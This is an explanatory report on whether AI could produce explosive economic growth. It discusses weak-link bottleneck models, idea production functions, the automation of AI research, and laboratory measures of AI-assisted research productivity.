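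They consider nine objections and judge most of the main ones unlikely to prevent explosive growth. For example, governments could restrict large training runs or require people to supervise AI in courts and hospitals, but the economic and military rewards would make such rules hard to maintain worldwide. Britain tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and restricting machinery exports, but abandoned the policy by the 1840s after decades of smuggling.

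They estimate that the world could use about a hundred times as much built-up land as it does now, and that energy use could grow by even more. If the economy grew 30% a year and used resources no more efficiently than today, it would need a hundred times as much of them within 18 years. These limits would allow a period of explosive growth but could end it fairly soon. Past accelerations in growth also eventually ran into new obstacles, such as slower population growth. From that record alone, they calculate a 40% chance that some new obstacle appears before the growth rate rises tenfold, though they lower the figure after examining the likely obstacles.

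Several unlikely objections can still add up to a serious doubt. If nine independent objections each had a 10% chance of being right, the chance that all nine were wrong would be only 39%. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against multiplying the odds this way, because several of their objections depend on how badly a few unautomated tasks hold back the others. They give even odds because they judge that the model results are strong but take growth theory far beyond the conditions in which economists have tested it.

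### Ordinary work or research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett argue that AI will add most to the economy by doing ordinary jobs rather than research. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and they attribute only 0.4 percentage points of that to public and private research combined. The country also spends about twenty times as much on all labour as on research labour, so automating ordinary work would replace a much larger cost.

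The growth figures probably understate the importance of research. In these figures, about half of the rise in productivity comes from extra equipment per worker, but without new technology, each addition would have raised output by less and less. The argument against research as the main source of growth is stronger for a fully automated economy, where machines can keep multiplying without these diminishing returns. Erdil and Barnett also test an assumption more favourable to research, that it drives all growth in total factor productivity. Even then, a 1% increase in research spending raises output only about half as much as a 1% increase in labour.

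Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI could take over research before other jobs. They judge that AI could do only six of fourteen medical scientists' tasks with abstract reasoning alone, and only one of the five most important. The others include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. These classifications are guesses, but they illustrate why a system able to do a researcher's whole job would need physical skill and the ability to manage long projects. Erdil and Barnett expect that such a system could do most other jobs too.

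They agree that automating all research and nothing else would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they expect AI to replace people in many ordinary jobs before either science or the economy accelerates dramatically. If they are right, the spread of AI through offices, shops and factories would be a better sign of an approaching jump in growth than AI's first discoveries.

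## Why unautomated tasks can hold growth down, even after AGI

Even if AI spreads through most offices, shops and factories, growth may stay slow because of weak links, the essential tasks that improve slowly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that machines would have to take over the vast majority of weak links before growth could accelerate. He notes that people have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they aren't 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

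Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, traces the idea to a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer drew on the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle, a failure that better engines would not have prevented.

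### The weak-link formula

Suppose a commuter spends half an hour on a train and half an hour walking. A train that took no time at all would halve the journey, and nothing else the railway did could shorten it further. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply similar reasoning to the economy. If AI makes some tasks free and unlimited, and the inputs to all other tasks stay fixed, output rises by a factor of

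(1 − s)^(−e/(1 − e))

Here, s is the share of income that the newly free tasks earned beforehand, and e is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The formula applies when e is below 1.

The easiest case to follow is e = 0.5, where 1/Y = a/X + b/Z. Here Y is output, X is the tasks AI takes over, Z is the remaining tasks, and a and b are constants. The share of 1/Y that comes from a/X equals s, the share of income earned by the tasks AI takes over. If X becomes infinite, a/X falls to zero and 1/Y falls to (1 − s) times its old value, so output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s).

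| Share of income earned by tasks that become free | Output if e = 0.3 | Output if e = 0.5 | Output if e = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

The first row is Jones's example of infinite software. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would make the US about 2% richer. The largest gains come from the last tasks. With e = 0.5, making the first 90% of tasks free multiplies output by ten, and making the next 9% free multiplies it by ten again.

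The columns differ so much that e matters as much as the number of tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat those figures as upper limits on e, because firms can also respond to high wages by handing whole tasks to machines. The estimates all come from economies in which people still did much of the work, so they may not hold once machines do nearly everything.

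The formula also assumes that displaced workers don't move into the remaining tasks. In the example based on GATE's elasticity, workers did move, and automating 30% of tasks raised output to about 2.5 times its old level. If they hadn't, output would have risen to only about 1.7 times its old level.

### Why cheap things shrink as a share of the economy

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth tend to become a smaller part of the economy. Farming is the standard example. As food became cheaper, people ate only a little more of it and spent the savings on other things, including services that had hardly become more efficient. Economists call this "Baumol's cost disease" because the relative cost of those services rises.

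In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones combine Baumol's observation with automation. In their model, the owners of machines earn a larger share of income when machines take over more tasks, but the tasks machines already do get cheaper, which reduces that share. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, these two effects can balance. Growth then stays steady and workers still earn about two-thirds of income, even when machines do almost all tasks.

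Computers have followed Baumol's pattern. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even as computing power kept growing enormously. AI could follow the same pattern. If it made legal research almost free, legal research would become a tiny part of the economy, and improving it further would add very little to growth.

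The tasks left to people can also become more valuable. Jones gives radiologists as an example in slides from May 2026. There are more radiologists today than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them, and they earn more, because reading scans is only one part of their job.

### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much weak links have mattered in the United States since 1950. In their model, a person or a machine does each task, and a firm switches to the machine when it becomes cheaper. The switch itself adds nothing to productivity. If a typist and a machine both cost $40,000 a year, replacing the typist saves no money that year. The savings come later, because machines improve faster than people do.

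Their equation for TFP growth is:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline is growth from every source other than better machines, including people getting better at their own tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that it was at most −0.1% a year for US private business from 1950 to 2023. Capital earned 35% of income, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. This gives −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year, which matches measured TFP growth.

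Most of that growth required machines to keep taking over new tasks. If firms had used machines only for the tasks machines already did in 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth would not have happened, even if the machines had improved just as much.

The least certain input is the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. By these estimates, machines did a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of people's remaining tasks each year. If the true rate was half that, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement would fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and there would be much less reason to think automation was the source of past growth.

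### The simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and so increases research spending. But ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, which slows the loop.

They run the model at two speeds. In one version, AI continues the past trend of automation across US business, where machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the other, all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. Each version has three possible endings. The table gives growth in income per person from the March 2026 draft, the latest full version available.

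| What happens to the last tasks | AI continues the past | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines eventually do all of them | 2.0% at the start, 2.5% by 2075, explosive after 2100 | 4.2% at the start, 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040, infinite income before 2060 |
| The share left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Almost the same until about 2100, then a slow climb towards 19% | Explosive growth |
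| People always do 3% | Almost the same until about 2100, then a fall towards 0.5% | Faster growth at first, then an eventual fall towards 0.5% |

Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and later ones are somewhat higher. Jones's May slides show the slower path rising from 2.0% to 2.3%, 2.6% and finally 3.0%. On the faster path, the figures for the start, 2030 and 2040 become 4.7%, 7.3% and 13.0%. The yearly gap between machines and people had earlier been revised down, to 3.6 points in March from the 5 points reported in *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk the two economists gave in February.

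On the slower path, AI would hardly be noticeable in the growth figures for decades. Income per person in 2060 would be only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. The faster path starts with growth of more than 4%, about twice what the United States has achieved, so it's better read as a test of how far weak links can slow an economy with rapidly improving machines than as a forecast.

On the faster path, growth passes 6% by 2030 while people are still doing essential tasks, which counts against the claim that a jump needs full automation. Even explosive growth can occur if people's share of tasks keeps shrinking without reaching zero, though a permanent human share of 3% prevents it.

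The slower path could also easily have turned out differently in the long run. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback loop in one number, Φ. When Φ is below 1 and the population grows at rate n, growth in income per person eventually settles at

g = Φn / (1 − Φ)

With the paper's values of Φ = 0.95 and n = 1%, growth settles at 19% a year. With Φ = 0.9 it would be 9%, and with Φ = 0.8 only 4%. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes, and in the computer version Φ is about 2. An error of a few percent in Φ could therefore determine whether growth in the distant future is explosive, but it would make little difference to the next fifty years.

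### Will automation speed up?

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. He accepts much of Jones's reasoning but thinks robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades include calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth depends on. The elasticity would then stop mattering, because human labour would no longer limit growth.

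Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. For that share to fall to 1% in ten years, machines would have to take over about a quarter of the remaining tasks every year, fifteen times the historical rate. Even in the computer industry, the rate was only about 4%.

McCluskey answers that history is the wrong guide, because AI systems now learn skills that transfer between tasks, and the paper's data end between 2017 and 2023. He also cites a graph by the research group METR that shows AI completing longer and longer tasks. Those tasks are mostly computer work, so extending the trend to robots is an assumption. Jones gives self-driving cars as a warning. Driverless vehicles completed a desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005, more than twenty years ago. Their software was much less capable than that of today's robots, so the comparison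 doesn't refute McCluskey, but it shows how long a task can take to automate after a successful demonstration.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the structure of the model in an earlier draft. One objection is that new ideas in the model improve machines across all tasks, when companies would have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. This is a good point about the future, when the reward for removing the last bottlenecks would be enormous. However, inventors have long tried to automate expensive human tasks, and the historical rate of automation already reflects their work.

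Coey also proposes adding digital workers, whose numbers could grow as fast as companies invest in them. If they did only desk work, the weak-link formula would limit how much they could help. Even an unlimited supply would only make desk tasks free, and output would still depend on everything else. Digital workers would help more if they also improved the physical machines.

He also suggests that better machines could help people with the bottleneck tasks instead of replacing them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a better computer never makes an electrician faster at rewiring a house. If AI tools doubled what people could do in every remaining task, and machines could supply everything else without limit, output would double too. That would be a large one-time gain, but a lasting acceleration would require the tools to keep improving.

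Coey's remaining objections are that the model doesn't separate AI that improves AI from other research, and that it assumes AI won't change how research turns into ideas. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) do model separate research sectors in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, and find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them into a model.

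### New products and benefits outside GDP

Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks, so their model might miss growth from new products. They argue that a new task in a weak-link economy can easily reduce output, because it adds one more thing that has to go right. They therefore treat most inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. For example, farmers first tilled soil by hand, then with an ox, and now do it with a GPS-guided tractor. They also tried a version of the model with new products, which was more complicated but made many of the same predictions.

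Their reply depends on the new products still needing human work. A fully automated form of entertainment could expand without limit, and if that led people to care less about restaurants and live sport, a shortage of cooks and athletes would matter less. In the formula, that means a higher e. The table shows how much difference a higher e could make, but people would also have to accept automated substitutes for housing, medical care and childcare.

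GDP may also miss much of what AI achieves. Conversable Economist suggests that AI-assisted research could give people decades more of healthy life, which could matter more than faster growth. GDP records what patients pay for a treatment, which may be far less than the extra years are worth to them. This is a good reason not to judge AI by GDP alone, but it doesn't make a jump in economic growth more likely.

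### AGI without robots

Suppose an AGI can do every desk job but no robots can do general physical work. Jones and Tonetti work through a similar case. Workers receive about two-thirds of income, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of that pays for cognitive work, so s is one-third. With e = 0.3, making all cognitive work free and unlimited raises output by only about 19%. Conversable Economist reports the same 19% from Jones's published essay, but there cognitive labour is 50% of all inputs. With that share, the formula gives 19% if e is 0.2, the value McCluskey also attributes to Jones's work.

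The gain would be larger if displaced desk workers took up physical work. The next table assumes that all of them do, that they work as well as the people already doing it, and that the amount of capital doesn't change. The growth rates are in addition to ordinary growth.

| Elasticity e | Gain if nobody changes jobs | Extra growth per year over ten years | Gain if all desk workers move | Extra growth per year over ten years |
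|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% | 1.8% | 48% | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 4.1% | 100% | 7.2% |
| 0.75 | 238% | 13% | 368% | 17% |

None of these cases reaches the 30% threshold for explosive growth. If desk work became free within a decade, even the smallest gain would nearly double a rich country's growth per person during that decade. Conversable Economist expects changes of this size to take a few decades. Spread over thirty years, a 19% gain would add only about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth.

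The calculation leaves out what the AGI might invent. If it designed capable robots within a few years, the bottom rows of the first table would apply, where gains are much larger. Growth might stay fairly ordinary until the robots were in use.

### AGI held back by law, energy or slow adoption

Even if capable robots existed too, laws could reserve some work for people, such as judging criminal cases, prescribing medicine and teaching young children. If the reserved tasks earn 10% of income and everything else becomes free, output rises 2.7 times with e = 0.3 and tenfold with e = 0.5. Spread over twenty years, those increases would add about 5% or 12% a year to growth. Growth would then fall back towards the rate at which people improve at the reserved tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Such laws could prevent explosive growth from lasting, but they would still allow a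 very large jump.

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules can be kept in force worldwide, partly because training AI is getting cheaper. Their doubts are more convincing for a ban on advanced AI than for rules about particular jobs, since a country can require human judges without other countries' agreement. Governments may also have reasons to act early. Jones warns that AI's harms could arrive before most of its economic benefits, because an attacker needs to break only one link, for instance by hacking the financial system.

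Energy could be a bottleneck even if people no longer were, and McCluskey expects limits of this kind after 2030. Suppose energy earns 5% of income, its supply stays fixed and everything else becomes free. Output would grow 3.6-fold with e = 0.3 and 20-fold with e = 0.5. After that, the economy could grow only as fast as its energy supply, which might be 3% a year, or 20% if robots built power stations fast enough. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who cite physical limits rarely calculate how much growth those limits would still allow.

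The same gain in output could produce either a boom or ordinary growth, depending on how quickly AI is adopted. Jones notes that electricity and computers took about fifty years to change the economy. A tenfold increase in output means growth of 26% a year if it takes ten years, but less than 5% if it takes fifty. A 2.7-fold increase means 10% a year over ten years, or 2% over fifty. Jones expects AI's effects to take decades too, though he believes AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

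Some of AI's contribution may also only replace growth that older technologies no longer provide. Jones suggests that inventions such as electricity and the internet may have kept US growth near 2% a year for so long. If AI added two percentage points while other sources contributed one point less, growth would rise from 2% to 3%. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* treats the long record of 2% growth as a baseline that only strong evidence should overturn. But none of those earlier inventions could do most of the work people do, so the record is better evidence about tools and narrow AI than about AGI.

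## Whether automating research alone can make growth accelerate

Rich countries have kept growing at about 2% a year partly by putting more and more people into research. New ideas have become harder to find, so a fixed number of researchers would have made slower and slower progress. If AI could do the research, it would no longer be limited by the number of people available to do it. Growth might then accelerate even if people still did most other work.

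### The idea production function

Economists describe research with an equation that relates effort and existing knowledge to the rate of new ideas:

growth rate of A = c × S^m × A^(−b)

A is the level of technology, S is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent m measures how much extra effort helps. If m is 1, twice as many researchers make technology grow twice as fast. If m is lower, growth less than doubles because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If b is 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth rate the same researchers can produce.

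Suppose people do all the research and their number grows at rate n. The growing workforce pushes the growth rate up, and the increasing difficulty of finding ideas pulls it down. The two balance when technology grows at

g = mn / b

With m = 1, b = 0.5 and a research workforce that grows by 1% a year, technology grows by 2% a year. Faster growth couldn't last, because the difficulty of finding new ideas would increase faster than the workforce. If the workforce stopped growing, technology growth would fall towards zero.

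Now suppose AI does all the research, and research effort grows in proportion to A. This could happen if A were the quality of AI software, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing S with A in the equation gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(m − b)

If m is larger than b, each advance speeds up the next one, but if b is larger, progress slows even though machines do all the research. The table shows an example of each, starting from 10% growth.

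| Level of technology | Growth if m = 1, b = 0.5 | Years to get there | Growth if m = 1, b = 1.5 | Years to get there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 10% | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 10 | 5% | 20 |
| 16 | 40% | 15 | 2.5% | 60 |
| 64 | 80% | 17.5 | 1.25% | 140 |

In the accelerating case, each quadrupling takes half as long as the one before, so the equation gives infinite technology after 20 years, which economists call a singularity. No real economy could reach it, so the result means growth would keep rising until it met some limit the equation leaves out.

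Even complete automation of research doesn't guarantee that growth will accelerate, as the slowing case shows. The mathematician I. J. Good was therefore too confident when he wrote in the 1960s that a machine cleverer than people could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

If AI instead made research effort ten times as large and then stopped improving, growth would jump and later fall back to its old rate. The level of technology would end up 10^(m/b) times what it would otherwise have been, which is 100 times in the first case and 4.6 times in the second.

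### Estimates from past research

The ratio m/b determines which case applies, and researchers can estimate it from historical data. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) uses a version of this ratio called r, the number of times output doubles when total research input doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

The note cites Epoch AI's estimates of r for several kinds of software: about 1.4 for the efficiency of training image-recognition systems, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources), and 0.8 for computer chess. For AI software as a whole, it cites an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range is too wide to tell whether an AI research workforce would speed up or slow down.

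Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that automating software research could sustain an acceleration by itself. It gives 65% for designing better chips and 80% for producing more chips, which would also need robots. For all three together, it gives about 90%. These estimates assume that AI has already taken over the work in question, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles. They come from what Forethought calls a rough research note, and are judgements rather than calculations.

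### Several kinds of research at once

Davidson and colleagues model an economy in which advances in one kind of research speed up others. For example, better AI software makes chip designers more productive, and better chips let the economy run more AI researchers. They call this the technological feedback loop. The model also has an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research and computers.

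A made-up example shows why the links matter. Suppose a 1% improvement in software eventually leads to a further 0.6% improvement in software and a 0.5% improvement in chips, and a 1% improvement in chips leads to a further 0.6% in chips and 0.5% in software. Neither software research nor chip research could sustain itself alone, because each 1% improvement would lead to 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on. But a 1% improvement in both would lead to a further 1.1% in both, then 1.21%, so growth would accelerate.

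Their general condition applies the same test to more sectors. Growth becomes explosive, meaning its rate keeps rising, if the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the calculation requires labour's share of income, how quickly returns diminish in each kind of research, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. They take their estimates of diminishing returns from earlier studies of research and of AI software.

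The results require surprisingly little automation:

- If AI took over the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% would be enough for explosive growth.
- At 8%, the long-run growth rate would already double.
- Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in ordinary production, because chip research has run into diminishing returns much more slowly than other research.
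- If AI did all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else, the model would reach a singularity within six years.

These figures depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which the simple version of the model sets at exactly 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case). If AI did tasks that earned 13% of income, each doubling of the number of AI workers would raise output by about 9%, so the tasks left to people would never become weak links.

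With an elasticity below 1, each doubling would add less than the last. The authors acknowledge that the six-year result leaves out such bottlenecks, which they consider important. They find that growth can explode despite bottlenecks, but only if the share of tasks that AI does keeps rising quickly, which is a much more demanding condition than 13%.

The model's chip results also assume that chip research will keep yielding the returns it has in the past, but Forethought notes that experts think the current way of making chips is approaching fundamental limits. An economy only just past the 13% threshold, where the growth rate would start to climb, might take many decades to show any dramatic acceleration.

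One of the four authors, Anton Korinek, now works at Anthropic's research institute, though he did this research at the University of Virginia.

### Bottlenecks inside research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) looks more closely at the limits that the six-year result leaves out. He is a different economist from Charles Jones but applies similar weak-link reasoning to tasks within research, such as choosing a question, running an experiment and checking the result.

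His main examples use an elasticity of 0.5 between research tasks. This matches the typical value from a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, although that study compared the contributions of different people in a team rather than people and machines. Researchers' pay makes up about two-thirds of research spending. If machines became infinitely good at everything they did, research would speed up by a factor of

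1 / h²

where h is the share of today's research spending that goes on tasks people would still do.

| Share of researchers' tasks that AI takes over | h | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 50% | 0.33 | 9 times |
| 90% | 0.07 | 225 times |

In the first row, machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do. The weak-link formula would give a speed-up of only 1.5 times, but Jones gets 2.25 because laboratories in his model can move the money they save to the tasks that still need people.

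Even 2.25 may be too high, because microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings also count as machines. If AI accounts for half of the machine tasks and the rest stay as they are, the limit is 1.44.

How widely AI can be used therefore matters more than how intelligent it is. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over roughly half of researchers' tasks, however intelligent it becomes. If AI automates 80% of the tasks, machines only have to be about ten times as productive as they are now. Jones concludes that a transformation requires "substantial but not complete" automation of research. This contradicts the strict version of the claim that machines must replace people in nearly everything.

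He also describes a "double bottleneck". Even if research sped up tenfold in some fields, the fields where it didn't would hold back the whole economy. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, so a very capable AI might speed them up enormously. Drug development, however, depends on experiments with cells, animals and patients. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the structure of proteins, made one step of that work vastly faster but didn't speed up the whole process very much.

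Jones's limits apply at a fixed level of automation. His formula leaves out the feedback loop in which faster research leads to AI that can do more of the tasks, which is the main subject of Davidson and colleagues' paper. But his speed-ups are only the initial ones, and later gains will be smaller if ideas keep getting harder to find.

Jones calculates that if productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards would be about 50 times as high after 150 years, instead of roughly 15 times. Even an AI that fell well short of transforming research could raise growth by that much.

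### Could AI slow science?

In their 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that more research output means more progress. The number of scientific papers has grown far faster than most measures of scientific progress. They think progress is limited by the scientific community's ability to check, understand and build on results, so producing papers faster could make matters worse, like widening a road that leads to a crowded toll booth.

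They also worry that AI lets scientists predict things without understanding them. Astronomers once predicted the planets' movements fairly well with a model that put the Earth at the centre, and a better tool for adjusting that model might have delayed its replacement.

In the idea production function, AI could raise S, the measured effort, while lowering c, the progress each unit of effort produces. This argument is most persuasive for academic science, where careers depend on publications and many errors go unnoticed for years. It applies less to AI companies, which can measure whether a new algorithm makes training cheaper and have little reason to keep one that doesn't.

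### Does automated research need AGI?

In the six-year scenario, people still do 95% of the tasks outside software research. A system that could write and test AI software, but couldn't run a hotel or argue a court case, might be enough to start the acceleration. It would not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation. If such a system is possible, growth could accelerate without AGI arriving first.

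Software research also suits AI better than most jobs. The work happens on computers, experiments can finish in hours, and the results are numbers that a machine can check.

Critics can answer that "all software research" includes more than writing code. Researchers also decide which problems are worth a year's work, interpret confusing results, manage projects and persuade others to give them computing power. As Erdil and Barnett argued about medical scientists, an AI able to do all of that could probably do most other desk jobs too. Of their objections, only the one about physical work doesn't apply to software research.

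The 13% threshold doesn't settle the dispute because it leaves out weak links, the tasks that hold back output even when other tasks are automated. With weak links, AI has to keep taking over new tasks for growth to accelerate, and an AI that does so ends up close to general ability.

Companies that automate AI research intend to use it to build more general AI. If they succeed, AGI could arrive soon after the loop begins and before most of the effect on growth appears. The claim that faster growth requires AGI would then be wrong about how the acceleration starts, but roughly right in that AGI would exist by the time incomes were rising quickly.

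### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic's history of its research, *When AI builds itself*, describes a shift from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that write and edit whole files. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that code review is now the constraint because people still do it. Anthropic compared this to Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that when one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts limit the overall speed.

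*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several other measures that the company has published. The amount of code that each Anthropic engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a survey, staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. In a comparison of research decisions from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

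None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself is improving. Engineers who use AI may write longer code for the same result. People are also poor judges of their own speed, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold estimate very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers in various jobs reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The comparison of decisions is better evidence of research ability, but choosing well at one point in a project is easier than running the project.

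OpenAI has mainly published measures of how much AI its researchers use. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces an OpenAI chart showing the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the jump after July came from early access to GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September.

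Spending on the tools shows that OpenAI's researchers find them useful, since the same computers could run experiments instead, but it doesn't show what the researchers discovered with them.

The Decoder describes an outside test by METR based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Programmers had made 82 improvements, which together made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1% of speed took people about 16 hours and cost about $2,500. It then let six AI models try to improve an already highly optimised version, with budgets of up to $10,000, enough to pay for about four percentage points of human progress.

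AI agents had made only small contributions to the contest by then. METR published the test in July 2026, before Astra's release, so the newest models might do better.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. The robot can quickly pick the apples on the low branches, but how much it adds to the harvest depends on how many apples are out of its reach. A burst of early improvements from a new model is therefore weak evidence that the improvements will continue.

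### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Recursive self-improvement means AI that helps to improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues find the term too vague and ask about something more specific, a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies added no more researchers or computing power. They express the strength of the loop as three numbers multiplied together:

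return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI ability

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the result is above 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and it corresponds to m/b in the idea production function. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year, which gives a return of 1.

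AI ability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The index's relationship to computing power implies a value of 6.5 for the effect of better algorithms, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. To keep the loop going, those seven points would have to roughly triple research effort, which means each point must increase effective research by about 15%.

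They then estimate the actual effect, using a productivity figure they think is too high. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. If researchers are now four times as productive, each point has raised productivity by about 9%. Even at that rate, the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

This result is uncertain because the 9% is an average over 16 points, and the latest models probably added more per point than the early ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last nine points, the gain per point over those nine would have reached the threshold.

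The threshold could also be wrong. The paper uses a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but it also lists a 2026 estimate of tenfold. With the newer figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. Research effort has probably been growing faster too, given OpenAI's hundredfold increase, and that would push the threshold back up. Nobody outside the companies has the data to tell which change is larger.

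In a note for METR (2026), two coauthors call the calibration a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

If growth did begin to accelerate, the acceleration might not last. If AI can improve only some of the processes used in training, the others will limit progress. Research also requires computing power for experiments, which took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. Even a million AI researchers with good ideas would have to wait for computing power to test them.

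Progress in algorithms may also depend on larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. If this is true of algorithms in general, research by AI will stall unless companies keep building data centres. But the pattern may instead reflect what companies looked for, since they were building larger computers at the time and had little use for algorithms that worked best on small ones.

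Money could relieve some of these shortages. In a version of the model with economic loops, better AI raises revenue, which pays for more chips and data. This can happen within one company long before it affects national output. But local opposition to data centres might slow it down. Such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. AI could become very good at tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as optimising code or proving theorems, and use those skills to improve itself. It might still progress slowly at running a business or caring for patients, where good data are scarce and mistakes take months to appear. The researchers think a narrow acceleration is more likely than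 a broad one in the near future. AI research could then speed up greatly while economic growth barely changed, unless the faster research also led to a way to teach AI the other skills.

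## The forecasts of novel insights and what would fulfil them

Automated research can raise growth far beyond the AI industry only if AI contributes new ideas in fields such as medicine, energy and manufacturing. The heads of several AI companies have forecast that it soon will. People often quote these forecasts together, but a single useful result would fulfil one of them, while another requires machines that surpass Nobel Prize winners in most sciences.

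### What the company heads forecast

In his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June 2025, Altman wrote that "2026 will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". He didn't define a novel insight. He also wrote that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world, so he was more confident about insights than about robots.

He gave no growth figure, but expected the world to get richer so quickly that it could consider policies that were never realistic before. He mentioned both routes that growth theorists study. AI might do a decade of research in a year or even a month, and robots might run the whole supply chain that builds more robots. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 he told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", which Fortune takes to mean AI that surpasses humans, not the infinite growth of the economic models.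 This claim is hard to check, since his essay had already declared a year earlier that the takeoff had started.

OpenAI also has narrower targets. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected AI to be able to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first target, "according to our measurements". It defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

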